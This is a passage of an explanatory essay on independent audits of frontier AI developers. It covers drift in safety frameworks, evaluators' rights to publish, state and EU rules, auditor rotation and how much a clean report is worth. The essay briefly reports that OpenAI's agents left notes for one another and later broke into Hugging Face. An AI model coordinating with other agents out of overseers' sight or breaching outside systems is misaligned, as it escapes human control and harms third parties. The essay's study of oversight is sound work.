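A compliance audit compares what a company does with what its policy currently allows. To detect drift, the auditor has to compare current practice with the original standard. If policy and practice change together, a compliance audit will find no gap between them, however far both have moved from that standard.

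The invented developer from the register of forbidden logins raised its limit to 2 percent of test runs. Its next model, at 1.8 percent, would have passed a compliance audit, and the two after that, at 2.4 and 2.8 percent, would have failed. If the company then raised the limit to 3 percent, the following year's auditor could find another model at 2.8 percent compliant. An auditor with the first test plan would have asked about all four models, because that plan required staff to explain even one forbidden login.

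Real frameworks have changed too. An auditor who read only the current version of Google DeepMind's framework would not know that its threshold for AI research once included a number. Anthropic published five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, so even an audit of that year that checked only compliance would have to establish which version applied to each decision.

Compliance audits catch plain negligence and departures from an unchanged manual, which Snook calls practical drift. In Illinois, the audit report must include recommendations, so a thoughtful auditor could also recommend that the developer compare each new framework with its first, though that would depend on the auditor.

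Brundage and colleagues would judge a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies. The first two help because a company cannot rewrite them by itself. But best practice may loosen if several competitors relax their safeguards together, and regulations rarely specify details such as how many forbidden logins are acceptable. They also warn of a different problem, "configuration drift", in which a company changes a system after the audit, so the findings no longer apply to it.

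### Who can publish and who must respond

The evaluators had to negotiate for the right to publish. Amodei had written that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publications, according to unnamed sources cited in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (The Indian Express). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

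Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

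Apollo can publish its own conclusions about OpenAI and explain the limits on its work, but OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence. That restriction would especially weaken a finding of drift, because an auditor who writes that a standard has loosened needs to show the old limit, the new limit and the dates. Few of those details would help a competitor or an attacker, so the terms of a governance audit could exempt them from redaction.

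Publication may embarrass a company into acting, but it doesn't oblige the company to act. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks. The access is similar, but a bank inspector has more authority because they work for an agency that can order the bank to change.

Illinois comes closer to that. A redacted report must be published within 30 days, with copies for the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But an unwise change to a company's own limit might not violate the law. The European Commission has the most power, since it can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

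The table gives the position in late November 2026.

| Arrangement | Status | Past records | Staff | Repeat visits | Baseline | Publication | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing*, second level | Proposal | Samples of decisions and incidents | Several teams | Yearly or half-yearly, and after major events | Current policy, law and best practice | Summary or redacted report | Depends on regulators |
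| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Completed May 2026 | Incidents that companies reported | Limited | METR favours periodic reports | METR's own question about present risk | Public report | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Under way | Broad, with exclusions | Broad | Continuing presence | METR can choose | Yes, with narrow redactions | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Pilot agreed | Agreed models and periods | OpenAI selects | One four-month pilot | Agreed questions about models | Conclusions, with limits on evidence | None |
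| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | "Reasonably necessary" materials | Depends on the audit | Yearly | Law and current framework | Redacted report | Fines for violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; SB 813 in effect from 2027 | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Voluntary | Standards to come | Verifiers report yearly to the state | None for developers who stay out |
| EU AI Act | Fining powers since August 2026 | On demand | Law stresses documents and models | When the Commission chooses | Law | Commission decides | Yes, with fines |
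| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | Up to each company | Up to each company | Up to each company | Up to each company | Up to each company | None |

### Auditors who get used to what they see

An auditor who returns every year may come to share the company's idea of what is normal, and this can happen quickly. After about three months at NASA, Henry McDonald's team judged the next launch by comparing it with one that had nearly failed.

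METR reviewed risk reports by Anthropic in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, and now has staff on site there. There is no sign that METR's standards have slipped. But if its reviewers compared each report mainly with the one before, they could make the same mistake as NASA's engineers. Because METR publishes its reviews, other readers can compare them and check for this.

Financial ties can worsen the problem of auditors' familiarity with a developer. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic will pay Faculty, an AI business, directly for its work. Faculty's owner, the consulting firm Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies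 they assess.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending on one client for much of their income. They concede that the warning level often used in other professions, 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees, may be too strict for frontier AI because there are so few clients.

Rotating auditors is the obvious remedy, but it conflicts with the need for repeated visits, since a new auditor doesn't know which explanation the company gave two years ago. A sensible compromise would be to replace the team but keep its records. The new team would receive the original baseline and the list of decisions, and judge them before reading its predecessors' conclusions. Finding a new team may be difficult. According to the Indian Express article, one measure under discussion to protect trade secrets would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

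### What a clean report is worth

Critics of audits worry that a clean report will reassure people more than it should. They have a point. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30 percent chance that a developer has drifted, and an audit would detect drift 40 percent of the time without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance of drift is still

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 0.20

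or about 20 percent. If the audit could detect drift 90 percent of the time, a clean report would bring the chance down to about 4 percent. Readers therefore need to know what the auditor could have found, and a report that omits this is hard to use.

The four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* are meant to supply that information. In the sample conclusion for the lowest level, auditors report that they found no evidence in a three-week evaluation that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That claim is modest, but it could easily become "independently audited" in a press release. An early draft of California's SB 813 would also have given certification legal weight, by letting courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The provision does not appear in the summary of the final law.

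### Annual audits and false alarms

AI developers can change a lot in a year. OpenAI's agents left their first note to one another on 12 May 2026 and broke into Hugging Face 60 days later. A one-day visit on a random date in 2026 would have had about a 16 percent chance of falling between those two events. Annual audits are better suited to drift that develops over several releases, because the old decisions will still be on file when the auditor arrives.

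Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for changes in deployed systems. This is mostly sensible, but they treat governance as slow to change. One framework went through five versions in six months, which suggests that auditors should review at least the written policy whenever it changes, as they would a release or an incident.

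More frequent checks will produce more false alarms. Suppose an auditor traces 100 hazards, of which five show drift, and flags four of those five along with ten of the 95 sound ones. Ten of the 14 warnings are then false. If every warning stopped a release, the company would lose a lot of time for little benefit, and its managers would soon discount the auditor's warnings.

When auditors see a warning of drift, they should first require the company to explain it. In many cases the company can do so easily, for example by running last year's model on this year's test. Stopping a release makes sense if nobody can explain the change and the possible harm is severe. This approach keeps the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, but doesn't treat every warning as proof against them.

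### Evidence for the remedies

Rotating auditors has been standard practice in financial auditing for years, and some research supports it. A 2014 study by Clive Lennox and colleagues of compulsory changes of lead auditor at Chinese companies found that auditors made more corrections to the accounts in the departing lead's last year and the new lead's first. The departing lead may have been more careful because a successor was about to look at the work. It is uncertain whether this would carry over to AI developers, because AI auditors mostly lack the settled rules that accountants apply.

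There is stronger evidence for changing who picks and pays the auditor. In a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories received randomly assigned pollution auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors re-checked some of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the payment cannot depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors.

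Support for a fixed baseline comes mainly from hindsight about the O-rings and from Zhu's comparison of published frameworks. Nobody has tested whether auditors who use a fixed baseline find drift that other auditors miss.

Reviews triggered by an event have a mixed record. McDonald's team uncovered a dangerous habit at NASA in such a review but did not examine the tank's foam, and METR's investigation at OpenAI began only after the breach. Someone also has to recognize the event. OpenAI's on-call staff decided in June that the ExploitGym test could continue, so a rule requiring an audit only after a "serious incident" would probably not have triggered one. A change to a written limit would be a more dependable trigger, because the company has to edit a document to make the change.
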